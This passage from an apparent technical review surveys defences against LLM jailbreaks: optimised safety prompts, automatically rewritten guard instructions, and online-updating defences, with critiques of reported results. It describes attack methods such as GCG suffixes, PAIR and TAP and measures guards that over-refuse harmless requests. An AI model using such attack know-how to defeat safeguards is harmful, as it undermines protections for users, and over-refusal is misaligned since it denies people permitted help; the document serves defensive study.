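The 6% figure for GPT-4 appears in the paper's abstract, but the suffix barely helped GPT-4 against the same type of attack, PAIR, on HarmBench. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker HarmBench results to new attacks and new types of request. New attacks cannot explain the PAIR results, because PAIR was one of the three attacks used in the search. The wider range of requests and the different judge are more likely reasons.

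On harmless requests, the suffix hardly changed MMLU scores but lowered MT-bench scores from 6.57 to 5.96 for Vicuna and from 9.32 to 9.20 for GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues observed no unnecessary refusals but did not report a false refusal rate. Models sometimes mentioned the suffix in their replies, mostly when the request was short. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding the suffix only to longer requests, which would leave short harmful requests without this protection.

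### Directed Representation Optimization

PAT and RPO use the target model mostly to search for a defence prompt. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) began by asking what a safety prompt does inside the model. It might help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or simply make refusal more likely.

They used GPT-3.5 to generate 100 pairs of harmful and harmless questions that share a verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials, and checked the results by hand. They then compared the activations of eight open models, each with about 7 billion parameters. The models already separated the harmful questions from the harmless ones without a safety prompt. Adding one moved both kinds of question in a direction that made refusal more likely, but did not noticeably increase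 the separation. With a standard safety prompt, Llama 2 refused 21 of the 100 harmless questions, up from 4 without one.

This suggests a better use of a safety prompt, which is to move harmful requests towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. Zheng and colleagues' method, DRO, starts with *h*, the activations of the model's top layer at the last token of the input. It compresses *h* to four numbers, *g*(*h*), and fits a formula that predicts refusal:

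*f*(*h*) = *w*ᵀ*g*(*h*) + *b*

The learned weights *w* point in the "refusal direction". DRO then takes a handwritten safety prompt, turns it into embeddings and adjusts them while the model's own weights stay fixed. For each request, it measures how far the adjusted prompt has moved the activations along the refusal direction:

Δ = *f*(*h* with the adjusted prompt) − *f*(*h* with the original prompt)

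loss for a harmful request = −ln σ(Δ)

loss for a harmless request = −ln(1 − σ(Δ))

If Δ is 0, both losses are 0.69. If Δ is 2, the loss falls to 0.13 for a harmful request but rises to 2.13 for a harmless one. The embeddings therefore have to produce a positive Δ for harmful requests and a negative Δ for harmless ones. DRO has no adjustable *α*, but the two losses count equally because there are 100 examples of each kind of request.

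Another term penalises changes to the rest of the activations so that the model keeps its other abilities. Without this term, the models' average win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell from 63.5% to 52.6%.

On 100 AdvBench requests, the eight models complied with an average of 49.4% without a safety prompt, 10.3% with Llama 2's handwritten prompt and 1.4% after DRO had adjusted that prompt. On 100 new harmless questions, DRO reduced refusals from 7.1% to 2.0%. Llama 2 still refused more of these questions with the DRO prompt (5%) than with no prompt (1%), but fewer than with the handwritten one (19%).

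The harmless questions were also fairly easy. Zheng and colleagues generated them in the same way as the training questions and removed any that GPT-3.5 refused. The result supports DRO's account of how safety prompts work, but it doesn't show how a model with a DRO-optimised prompt would handle requests that sound dangerous.

DRO's vectors are hard to convert into a text prompt for another model. When Zheng and colleagues replaced each adjusted embedding with its nearest token, they almost always recovered the original handwritten prompt, because the changes that improved it were too small to produce different tokens.

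### Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization

PAT, RPO and DRO each produce one prompt and use it for every request. In *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead train a small network that produces a different vector for each request.

The method, DDPO, first finds the layer where harmful and harmless requests look least alike. For each layer *l*, it takes the activations at the last token of every request and calculates

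score(*l*) = average cosine similarity between harmful and harmless requests

*N* = the layer with the lowest score

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. In the five models that Obidov and colleagues studied, layer *N* was between 62% and 81% of the way through. They interpret this to mean that early layers handle surface features, later ones represent what the request means, and the last ones prepare the reply.

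DDPO then handles each request in four steps:

1. The target model processes the request as far as layer *N*.
2. The small network reads the activations at the request's last token, *h*(*N*), and calculates a defence vector, *e* = MLP(*h*(*N*)). (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple type of neural network.)
3. The vector fills an empty position at the end of the request, and the remaining layers process it with everything else.
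4. The target model writes its reply, using the same vector throughout.

Only the small network needs training. Its loss is the two-sided objective with a separate weight for each side:

*L* = *λ*(harmful) × *L*(harmful) + *λ*(harmless) × *L*(harmless)

For a target model with 4,096 activations per layer, the network has about 4.2 million weights, compared with several billion in that model.

The training set included 50 attack examples, some handwritten and some from GCG, a method that uses gradients to find an attack suffix. Obidov and colleagues then tested DDPO on nine kinds of attack, with 230 new prompts for each. They also used 500 harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a request for help from a student who had "bombed" a test. They ran PAT, RPO and DRO on the same prompts. Each cell below gives the average attack success rate, followed by the share of harmless prompts that the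 model answered helpfully.

| Target model | No defence | PAT | RPO | DRO | DDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.8% / 94.5% | 5.7% / 75.8% | 2.6% / 70.6% | 1.6% / 92.4% | 0.8% / 97.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.6% / 69.4% | 8.7% / 68.4% | 3.5% / 70.0% | 6.1% / 76.2% | 1.4% / 93.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 35.4% / 90.9% | 21.3% / 79.0% | 3.0% / 11.8% | 16.2% / 85.4% | 0.7% / 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59.5% / 91.5% | 62.1% / 86.8% | 58.0% / 97.6% | 40.1% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 94.6% |
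| OpenChat-7B | 71.2% / 96.5% | 69.3% / 96.2% | 71.4% / 89.2% | 62.9% / 98.0% | 1.0% / 95.6% |

The fixed prompts did little to protect DeepSeek and OpenChat, which were the easiest models to attack. This fits Xie and colleagues' idea that a reminder works only if the model already has safety training. DDPO protected all five models and made four of them more willing to answer harmless prompts. This increase was largest for Llama 2, which had refused many harmless prompts even without a defence.

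An additional experiment suggests that the defence needed a new vector for each request. Obidov and colleagues trained a single fixed vector on the same data and inserted it at the same layer. Attacks then succeeded 47.2% of the time on Vicuna and 79.3% on OpenChat, both higher than with no defence.

DDPO's advantage over the older methods is less certain, because those methods did much worse in Obidov and colleagues' tests than in their own papers. Zheng and colleagues reported a 4% success rate for GCG on OpenChat with DRO, while Obidov and colleagues measured 58%. One possible reason is that Zheng and colleagues used GCG suffixes made for Llama 2. RPO hardly affected Vicuna-13B's MMLU score in Zhou and colleagues' test, but in the newer tests it cut the score from 54.7% to 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Either the original results don't carry over to this setting or the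 reruns didn't reproduce the methods well.

DDPO also resembles the probes in Anthropic's cascade. Its small network reads activations at the layer where harmful and harmless requests are easiest to separate, and it can learn to push the model towards refusing or answering. A simple probe at that layer, followed by a stock refusal, might stop as many attacks. Obidov and colleagues compared DDPO only with other defence prompts, so it is unknown whether injecting a vector has any benefit over just blocking the request.

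*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) describes Sentinel, a defence that uses the model's internal signals to choose a plain-text reminder for each request. The tests used jailbreaks that had worked before and harmless requests that the model had tended to refuse.

| Reminder | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 88.7% |
| Self-reminder | 41.0% | 83.6% |
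| Always about safety | 30.5% | 85.2% |
| Always about helpfulness | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| Sentinel | 35.2% | 55.7% |

Sentinel stopped nearly as many attacks as the safety reminder and caused far fewer false refusals. It needs access to the model's internals to choose a reminder, even though the reminder itself is text.

### Do optimised prompts cause fewer false positives than filters?

Obidov and colleagues write that prompt optimisation typically has lower false positive rates than filtering. They cite the papers on PAT, RPO and DRO, along with *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, by Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023). None of the four papers directly compared the false positive rates of an optimised prompt and a filter.

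Jain and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds very improbable. The filter is good at catching gibberish attack suffixes, but it also flagged an average of 6.3% of the harmless prompts in AlpacaEval, a public test set of ordinary instructions, or 8.9% when it checked the text in short segments. These false-positive rates are for one simple filter, and the paper did not test an optimised defence prompt.

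Mo and colleagues compared PAT with a perplexity filter, but they measured the effect on harmless use only through MT-bench and MMLU. The differences were small. On Vicuna-7B, PAT scored 6.68 on MT-bench and the filter scored 6.52. Zhou and colleagues compared RPO with a perplexity filter only on attacks. Zheng and colleagues measured false refusals, but they compared their method with other safety prompts.

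Obidov and colleagues' own results give little support to the claim for fixed prompts. The share of harmless prompts that Llama 3 answered fell by 19 percentage points with PAT and by 24 with RPO. DDPO did much better, but the experiment did not include a filter.

*SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) compares several defences more directly, using Llama-3.1-8B and the safe prompts in XSTest. On a measure labelled "AR", apparently the share of prompts answered, RPO scored 64.6% and the handwritten self-reminder scored 90.1%. Self Eval, in which a language model checks for harm, scored 95.6%, and Prompt Guard, a small classifier, scored 0%.

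RPO was not clearly safer than the self-reminder either. Nine attacks succeeded an average of 10.0% of the time against RPO and 6.4% against the self-reminder. Most of RPO's average came from a single attack that succeeded 64% of the time. RPO did better than the self-reminder on three attacks, worse on three and equally well on three.

Filters vary too much in design for a general claim about their false positives. Wang and colleagues found that some guards that stopped most attacks, including GuardReasoner when it read only the request, also flagged comparatively many harmless requests. The threshold also matters. Cognetti and Krishnamachari's filter caused few or many false refusals depending on the threshold they set, so the same optimised prompt could look better or worse than the filter.

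## Rewriting a guard's instructions automatically

A prompt optimiser can also work without gradients, by having a language model suggest new wording and testing whether it works better. This requires only running the model and scoring its answers, so it also works with commercial models. The resulting prompt is in ordinary language, which the deployer can read and correct.

Automatic rewriting suits monitoring agents particularly well. A monitor's verdict on a labelled request is either right or wrong, so software can score thousands of verdicts without a person reading them.

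### The search loop

Most prompt optimisers of this kind repeat the same steps:

1. Run the current prompt on labelled examples, such as requests marked harmful or harmless.
2. Score the verdicts.
3. Propose a new prompt by changing the instruction, the worked examples in the prompt (called demonstrations) or both.
4. Score promising proposals on a validation set, which is a separate group of labelled examples, and keep the best.

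The aim is to find

*p*(best) = argmax over *p* of the average of *μ*(verdict on *x* with prompt *p*, correct label of *x*)

where *x* is an example and *μ* is the metric. In the simplest case, *μ* is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. No search can cover every possible prompt, so in practice the optimiser returns the best one it has tried.

A popular tool for this is DSPy, an open-source toolkit for building programs out of calls to language models. The developer declares the inputs and outputs, for example a request as the input and a safe-or-unsafe verdict with reasoning as the output, and DSPy turns the declaration into a full prompt. Because the prompt's wording is separate from the rest of the program, an optimiser can replace it without changing the code.

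### MIPROv2

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong et al., 2024) introduced the MIPRO optimiser. MIPROv2, the version now in DSPy, is built on the same three-stage idea.

1. MIPRO runs the program on training examples. When the final answer is right, it saves the input, the reasoning and the answer as a possible demonstration. It groups these into several sets.
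2. A language model writes several candidate instructions. To help it, MIPRO supplies a summary of the data, a summary of the program, some demonstrations and earlier prompts with their scores.
3. MIPRO searches for the combination of instruction and demonstrations that scores best.

With ten instructions and ten sets of demonstrations, one monitor has 100 possible prompts, and a system with two monitors has 10,000 combinations. Testing them all would take a lot of compute, so MIPRO tests one combination at a time on a small random batch of examples and uses the scores to update a statistical model of which choices work well.

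This statistical model, a tree-structured Parzen estimator, sorts past trials into a better group and a worse group. It then favours choices with a high value of

(share of better trials that used the choice) / (share of worse trials that used it)

Suppose instruction 4 appeared in 6 of the 10 better trials and 5 of the 40 worse ones. Its ratio is 0.6 / 0.125, or 4.8, so MIPRO will try it more often. A good score on a small batch may be luck, so MIPRO periodically runs the combinations with the best averages on the full set of examples. It returns the one that scores highest on the full set.

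MIPRO's weakness is that it writes all its candidate instructions before the search begins. If they all overlook the same kind of attack, the search can only choose the least bad one.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested MIPRO on seven tasks with Llama 3 8B. It beat the other optimisers on five, by as much as 13% in accuracy. Choosing good demonstrations often mattered most, but instructions became more important when a task had conditional rules. Safety policies tend to have many such rules, for example a ban on discussing weapons with an exception for history lessons, so a guard probably needs good instructions as well as good demonstrations.

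### GEPA

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimiser that writes new instructions throughout the search, using what went wrong with earlier ones. The name is short for "Genetic-Pareto". It divides the labelled examples into a feedback set, which it learns from, and a validation set, and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a "parent" from the pool of prompts found so far.
2. Run the parent on a small batch from the feedback set.
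3. Show a language model the prompt, the outputs and the scores, along with any written feedback, and ask it to work out what went wrong and revise the instruction.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same batch. If it scores higher than its parent, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

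The written feedback lets GEPA learn more from each mistake than a score of 0 would. If a guard wrongly flags a request, for example, a reviewer might explain that the request was harmless because the user wanted to recover their own account. Agrawal and colleagues suggest adding such explanations to the training examples where people have written them.

The "Pareto" in GEPA's name refers to how it picks parent prompts. It excludes any prompt that is dominated, meaning that another prompt does at least as well on every validation example and better on at least one. GEPA can therefore pick prompts that do well on particular examples, even if their average is lower. Always picking the prompt with the best average could leave the search stuck with variations on one idea.

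Suppose the validation set has only four requests, and three prompts give these verdicts:

| Prompt | Role-play attack | Encoded attack | Medical question | History question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | 75% |
| B | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | 50% |
| C | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | 50% |

Prompt A dominates C, so C cannot be a parent. B has the same average as C, but it is the only prompt that catches the encoded attack, so it stays eligible. As *AdaGEPA* (2026) explains, GEPA then picks among the remaining prompts in proportion to the number of examples on which each is best or tied for best. A has three such examples and B has two, so B has a 40% chance of being the next parent. A revision of B might still catch encoded attacks and fix B's other mistakes.

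Agrawal and colleagues compared the two optimisers on six tasks, none of which was jailbreak detection. The tasks included mathematics, answering questions from several documents and keeping users' private details out of requests to another model. The overall gain was 13% with GEPA and 5.6% with MIPROv2.

Similar loops can revise more than a prompt. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes HARD, a system that selects where to intervene in an agent's operation and then uses records of the defence's failures to improve it.

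### One round on a guard prompt

An optimiser improves whatever the metric measures, so a poorly chosen metric can ruin a guard. Suppose a deployer runs GEPA on a guard whose instruction is "Flag the request if the user wants to do something harmful." The validation set has 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

1. GEPA runs the instruction on six requests from the feedback set. The guard allows all three harmless ones but catches only one of the three harmful ones. It misses a request for a phishing email "for a film script" and a request for malware "for a class".
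2. The language model reads these failures and decides that the guard is too ready to believe users' excuses. It writes a new instruction: "Flag any request that mentions hacking, weapons or drugs, whatever reason the user gives."
3. GEPA runs the new instruction on the same six requests. The guard now catches all three harmful ones, but it also flags someone asking how to recover a hacked email account.
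4. The new instruction beats the old one by 3 to 1 on caught attacks and by 5 to 4 on correct verdicts. It therefore passes the check under either metric, and GEPA scores it on the validation set.

The first two rows below show the result. The other rows show a later revision and the most extreme instruction possible.

| Instruction | Harmful flagged, of 50 | Harmless flagged, of 50 | Caught attacks | Correct verdicts |
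|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 | 2 | 72% | 84% |
| Flag any mention of hacking, weapons or drugs | 48 | 21 | 96% | 77% |
| The same, with exceptions for self-protection and history | 45 | 4 | 90% | 91% |
| Flag everything | 50 | 50 | 100% | 50% |

If the metric counts only caught attacks, the new instruction scores very well, because its 21 false alarms don't lower the score. In later rounds, GEPA will present only missed attacks as failures, so the language model will tend to broaden the instruction rather than narrow it. The search drifts towards an instruction that flags everything, since that would get a perfect score.

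If the metric counts all correct verdicts, the new instruction scores worse than the original. It still enters the pool, and GEPA can choose it as a parent because it catches attacks that the original misses. When GEPA does, its false alarms count as failures, and the language model can add the exceptions shown in the third row.

Counting correct verdicts on a balanced set treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. A deployer who disagrees can use

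score = detection rate − *w* × false positive rate

and choose the weight *w*. With these numbers, the instruction with exceptions wins for any *w* between about 0.18 and 4.5. A lower weight favours a broader instruction and a higher one favours the original. The choice of *w* plays the same role as *α* in the gradient methods, and like *α* it has to be set before the search.

### A jailbreak detector optimised for recall

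Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025), in *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, optimised a jailbreak detector for recall alone. They used DSPy with GPT-4o-mini, with 50 prompts for training, 60 for development and another 50 for testing. DSPy selected demonstrations but did not change the instruction. They had planned to consider optimising the instruction too, but they used the model through Microsoft's Azure service, whose content filter kept blocking the jailbreaks and interrupting the search.

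| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | Prompts blocked by Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 100% | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4 |
| DSPy, not optimised | 82.4% | 77.7% | 80.2% | 8 |
| DSPy, optimised | 100% | 86.4% | 92.7% | 6 |
| DSPy, not optimised, majority vote | 92.6% | 89.2% | 91.0% | 2 |

Precision rose along with recall, so the detector did not drift towards flagging everything. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the search could not write a broader instruction and so was unlikely to cause that drift.

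The sample is also small. The optimised detector's figures correspond to catching 19 of 19 jailbreaks and flagging 3 of 25 harmless prompts. A detector that misses one jailbreak in ten would still catch 19 in a row about 14% of the time. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the high recall is partly due to Azure, which removed some of the jailbreaks before the detector could judge them. Taking a majority vote of several answers raised F1 almost as much without any optimisation.

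The paper also gives an accuracy of 59% for the handwritten prompt, which cannot be right. If a detector has 100% recall, its only errors are false alarms, so its accuracy cannot be lower than its precision. Even if Lemos and colleagues counted the four blocked prompts as errors, the accuracy would be at least 66%.

A second experiment compared optimising for recall with optimising for correct verdicts. The task was to detect faulty code, and DSPy again selected only demonstrations. Recall was a poor target for GPT-4o-mini because the original prompt already caught every fault. That prompt's precision was 58.4%, which rose to 63.7% when optimising for recall and 75.5% when optimising for correct verdicts. Recall was only 1.4 points lower with the second metric than with the first. Recall was a better target for Llama 3.1 70B, which missed many faults with the original prompt and had a recall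 of 70.6%. Optimising for recall raised its F1 from 75.6% to 83.3%, compared with 79.1% when optimising for correct verdicts.

Lemos and colleagues also used MIPROv2 to rewrite a very basic instruction for the same task, without demonstrations. Accuracy rose from 37.3% to 74.0%. But about half of the test items were faulty, so the original prompt did worse than random guessing. Some of the gain may have come from explaining the task properly, which a person could have done in a few minutes.

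### How AegisLLM's instructions were tuned

Cai and colleagues tested prompt optimisation on a larger scale with AegisLLM, whose orchestrator screens each request before the target model answers. In this experiment, the orchestrator had to flag questions about biological, chemical and cyber threats. Flagged questions got a random answer.

Cai and colleagues gave MIPRO 50 WMDP questions, which the orchestrator should flag, and 50 MMLU questions, which it should allow. They used 20 of the 100 for training and 80 for validation. The metric rewarded correct verdicts and penalised both false flags and misses, which avoids the worst of the drift described above.

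The paper's abstract says AegisLLM needs "only 20 training examples", but this leaves out the 80 that MIPRO used to choose between prompts, so repeating the procedure would take 100 labelled questions. That is still a small number, and the search took fewer than 300 model calls, far fewer than training a classifier on thousands of examples would require.

Cai and colleagues then compared the initial and optimised prompts on four models. The table gives the average flag rate over WMDP's three subjects, the flag rate on MMLU, and *d′* calculated from those two rates.

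| Model | WMDP flagged | MMLU flagged | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% → 97.9% | 5.4% → 8.3% | 2.3 → 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled Llama 8B) | 85.5% → 93.5% | 12.7% → 7.5% | 2.2 → 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87.7% → 95.2% | 2.9% → 1.4% | 3.1 → 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 68.1% → 89.6% | 3.7% → 4.9% | 2.3 → 2.9 |

All four models flagged more of WMDP after optimisation. Llama 3 and GPT-4o also flagged more of MMLU, while DeepSeek and Qwen flagged less. Since *d′* rose for every model, the optimised prompts made the models better at telling the two benchmarks apart, not just stricter.

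Much of the gain came from cybersecurity questions, where optimisation raised GPT-4o's flag rate from 49.0% to 81.3%. Biology had less room for improvement, and Qwen's flag rate there fell from 97.1% to 92.8%.

The effect on MMLU scores was also mixed. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 74.8%, Llama 3's fell by 1.4 points and Qwen's rose by 0.6 points. DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 63.6% to 62.2%. Cai and colleagues report a 5.2% improvement in DeepSeek's MMLU performance, but that figure is the drop in its flag rate.

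The validation set was too small to reveal changes of this size reliably. If half of the 80 questions came from MMLU, a flag rate of 5.4% would mean about two false flags and 8.3% would mean about three. MIPRO could easily have missed the rise in Llama 3's false flags.

### What the optimised prompts contain

Because the optimised prompts are text, anyone can inspect them. Cai and colleagues print several in full, and they contain some surprising errors.

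The optimised orchestrator prompt for Llama 3 has a short instruction and 16 demonstrations. Part of the instruction explains what "the proposed instruction aims to" do. The model that wrote it apparently included its own notes, and MIPRO kept them because the prompt scored well.

One demonstration is a textbook biology question about an experiment that cloned frogs. The prompt labels it as one to flag, on the grounds that manipulating genetic material could have implications for bioweapons. The DeepSeek prompt contains the same question, labelled "safe". MIPRO is supposed to save only demonstrations with correct answers, so the labels or the scoring must have been wrong in one of the two runs. The mistake may have contributed to the rise in Llama 3's false flags.

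The jailbreak version has a more serious problem. Its evaluator checks replies, but its demonstrations include polite refusals labelled "unsafe", such as a reply that declines to explain how to make a dangerous object. The labels probably described the requests, so when the target model refused a harmful request, its refusal was still labelled "unsafe".

This does little direct harm, because the system replaces a flagged refusal with another refusal. But it teaches the evaluator that a refusal is a sign of danger, when its purpose is to find harmful replies. No reply in the demonstrations helps with any of the harmful requests.

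The evaluator's instruction also has a specific case written into its general rule. It states that the reply under review "is attempting to justify and promote harmful ideologies" and includes a sample reply praising the Holocaust. An evaluator that followed this literally would assume that every reply promoted harmful ideologies.

Despite these errors, the full system refused few harmless requests in PHTest. A prompt can therefore score well without being sensible, and reading it can reveal faults that the benchmark missed. Cai and colleagues compared initial and optimised prompts only on WMDP and MMLU, so it is unclear whether optimisation made AegisLLM better or worse at resisting jailbreaks.

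### Adapting to new attacks

Attackers keep inventing jailbreaks, so a deployer might want to update a guard's prompt after seeing a few examples of a new one. Cai and colleagues measured how well this works using the 15 strongest StrongREJECT attacks. They tuned AegisLLM on five examples from each of 5, 10 or all 15 attacks, and always tested it on the full set.

| Attacks used for tuning | Attacks refused | PHTest prompts refused | Attack types not seen in tuning |
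|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.7% | 8.7% | 10 of 15 |
| 10 | 67.0% | 9.0% | 5 of 15 |
| 15 | 73.0% | 10.3% | 0 of 15 |

AegisLLM's highest refusal rate, 73.0%, came after it had seen every type of attack in the test, and it still failed to refuse more than a quarter of the attacks. The figure measures how well the system handles new examples of familiar attacks, and that is no evidence for Cai and colleagues' conclusion that it generalises from a few examples to a broader range of attacks.

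The other two figures mix familiar and unfamiliar attacks. A rough calculation can separate them. Assume that the attacks are equally hard and that AegisLLM always refuses 73% of familiar ones. To get 60.7% overall after seeing five, it must refuse about 55% of the unfamiliar ones:

(5 × 73% + 10 × 55%) / 15 = 61%

The same 55% also fits the second row:

(10 × 73% + 5 × 55%) / 15 = 67%

Tuning on five examples of an attack seems to raise the refusal rate by roughly 18 percentage points. We can't tell whether the 55% reflects any generalisation, because Cai and colleagues give no result for a system tuned on none of the 15 attacks. The system might already have refused about half of them with its initial prompt.

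### Overfitting

A prompt overfits when it works better on the examples used to tune it than on new ones. The simplest cause is writing those examples into the prompt, as in AegisLLM's evaluator. Choosing the candidate prompt that scores best on the examples can also cause overfitting, even if the prompt contains none of them.

Suppose an optimiser tries 30 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and keeps the one that scores highest on 80 validation examples. If the prompts' scores varied independently, the best would typically get about 77 of the 80 right, or 96%. That would look like a gain of 6 points, even though the chosen prompt was no better than the rest. Real prompts tend to make many of the same mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but the chosen prompt's validation score will usually still be higher than its true accuracy.

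Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, measured the difference between gains on the examples used for selection and gains on new ones. They also studied which examples a language model should see when it revises a prompt, comparing nine strategies in a search based on GEPA. Qwen3.5-9B both answered the questions and revised the prompts. The five datasets covered mathematics (two sets), science, questions about several documents and instruction following, but no safety tasks.

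Each dataset had separate training, validation and test examples, typically 100, 150 and 150. Each of the 20 rounds tested the current prompt on 20 training questions. The model then usually wrote five revisions of the prompt, each based on a group of three answers, and the search scored the most promising one on the validation set.

| Dataset | Average gain on validation set | Average gain on test set |
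|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 12.7 points | 15.4 points |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 4.9 | −1.7 |
| HotpotQA (several documents) | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 10.7 | 2.9 |

On GPQA, the optimised prompts seemed better than the original but did slightly worse on new questions. On IFBench, nearly three-quarters of the apparent gain disappeared on new questions. On the two mathematics sets, the gain was larger on new questions than on the validation set, which overfitting cannot explain. Zhou and Cheng point out that the gap between validation gains and gains on new questions also depends on chance and the difficulty of each set, so it is only a rough guide to overfitting.

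Showing the model only failures gave the largest average gain on the test sets, 8.0 points, compared with 7.5 for a balanced mix of failures and successes. Most of the 8.0 came from LiveBench-Math, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other four datasets, showing only failures gained an average of 1.5 points, while the balanced mix gained about 2.3. The average therefore gives little reason to show a guard's optimiser only failures.

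If the model rewriting a guard's prompt is shown only missed attacks and false alarms, it may write a rule that blocks harmless requests the current prompt handles correctly. Zhou and Cheng measured this kind of damage as the share of test questions answered correctly with the original prompt but incorrectly with the new one. When the rewriting model was shown only failures, the share was 7.5% on LiveBench-Math but about 19% on both GPQA and IFBench. Including successes reduced the damage on GPQA and IFBench but increased it to 25.0% on LiveBench-Math, so it doesn't reliably solve the problem.

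Testing the revisions helped more consistently. When the model wrote new prompts without seeing any examples and they went straight to the validation set, the average test gain was 1.4 points. Checking the prompts on a few training examples first, and validating only the best one that improved, raised the gain to 4.5 points, compared with 3.6 from showing the model an ordinary mix of failures and successes. Having a language model choose the best revision by reading gained only 2.2 points. Some of the benefit of reflective optimisation may therefore come from trying many prompts and measuring the results, rather than from insight into why the old prompt failed.

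These results come from one model and one search per strategy and dataset, and a guard might behave differently. But for any task, the deployer needs a third set of labelled examples that the optimiser never uses to avoid inflated scores. For a guard, that set needs enough harmless requests to reveal a rise in false alarms. It must also include types of attack absent from the tuning data to test whether the new instructions work on unfamiliar attacks.

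## Defences that update while in use

Online adaptation means changing a defence while it is in use, in response to the traffic it handles. It may update a guard's weights, a defence prompt or a stored list of rules.

Online adaptation differs from tuning before release mainly in the data. Before release, developers choose the examples, know the labels and can test the finished version. Cai and colleagues worked this way when they tuned AegisLLM on new attacks. During online adaptation, users and attackers supply the examples, usually without labels, and the defence may have changed again by the time anyone tests it.

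### The argument for changing a defence

Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, base their case on iterative jailbreaks, in which software sends a request, reads the reply and uses it to write a better attempt. In their tests, PAIR could rewrite a request up to 20 times, and a related attack called TAP could try up to 40 prompts. The argument runs as follows:

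1. Attackers learn from refusals, because each reply helps them choose the next attempt.
2. A fixed defence gives them a fixed object to study. What they learn on the fifth try still holds on the fifteenth, and a prompt that works once will probably work again.
3. Failed attempts are informative for the defender too, because successive attempts tend to be similar. A defence that becomes stricter about requests like those it has just refused should be harder to wear down.
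4. The defence should therefore change as the attempts arrive.

The first two premises are fairly solid, but they show only that a fixed defence is at a disadvantage. A strong fixed defence might still withstand 40 attempts. The third premise holds only if the updates are quick and accurate enough to stop attacks without blocking harmless requests. Updating also creates a risk, because attackers' requests help to shape the defence.

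There is also a case for updating guards faster between releases. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the guard sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Updating it by hand took from a few days to a couple of weeks per threat, and staff could handle only three or four new threats a month.

Any update needs some sign of which requests were harmful. The target model's refusals and a judge model's scores are available immediately, but they include those models' mistakes. Users' reports are sparse and may be wrong, and staff review takes time.

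### A rewriter that learns from refusals

Kaneko and colleagues use a small language model, with at most 410 million parameters, to rewrite every request before it reaches the target model, which answers the rewritten version. Before release, the rewriter first learns to turn jailbreaks back into the plain harmful requests behind them. It then goes through reinforcement learning, which adjusts its weights to earn higher rewards.

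Let *y* be the target model's reply, *A* an answer that complies with the request and *D* a standard refusal. *S* measures the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the rewards are

*R*(harmless) = *S*(*y*, *A*) − max(0, [*S*(*y*, *D*) − *S*(*A*, *D*)] / [1 − *S*(*A*, *D*)])

*R*(harmful) = *S*(*y*, *D*) − max(0, [*S*(*y*, *A*) − *S*(*A*, *D*)] / [1 − *S*(*A*, *D*)])

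Suppose the answer and the standard refusal have a similarity of 0.2. If the target model gives exactly that refusal, the reward is 1 for a harmful request and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for a harmless one.

Live requests come without a reference answer or a label. If the reply contains any of 208 refusal phrases, the system treats the request as harmful and uses the reward

*R*(online) = *S*(*y*, *D*) − *α*‖*θ* − *θ*(release)‖²

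where *θ* is the rewriter's current weights. The second term penalises moving far from the weights it had at release. The system updates the rewriter after every five requests.

An iterative attack sends many similar requests, which push the weights in nearly the same direction each time. To stop the rewriter from overfitting to one attack, Kaneko and colleagues dampen the repeated part of each update. They split the gradient *g* into a part along *v*, the running average of past gradients, and a remainder:

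*g*(repeated) = [(*g* · *v*) / |*v*|²] *v*

*g*(new) = *g* − *g*(repeated)

*g*(used) = *λg*(repeated) + *g*(new)

The running average then becomes *βv* + (1 − *β*)*g*. The experiments used *λ* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.8. If *v* points along the first axis and *g* is (3, 4), the update uses (0.03, 4), which keeps 1% of the repeated part and all of the new part.

Kaneko and colleagues ran the attacks against the defended models and excluded the attack being tested from the rewriter's earlier training. Llama Guard judged the replies. The table averages the results over four attacks for GPT-4o mini and five for the other models.

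| Target model | No defence | Rewriter without online updates | Rewriter with online updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 67.8% | 42.8% | 27.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 84.4% | 53.6% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.2% | 55.0% | 32.4% |

Online updates reduced attack success by a further 15 to 23 percentage points, though more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded. Without damping, attack success on Llama 3 was 10.9 points higher.

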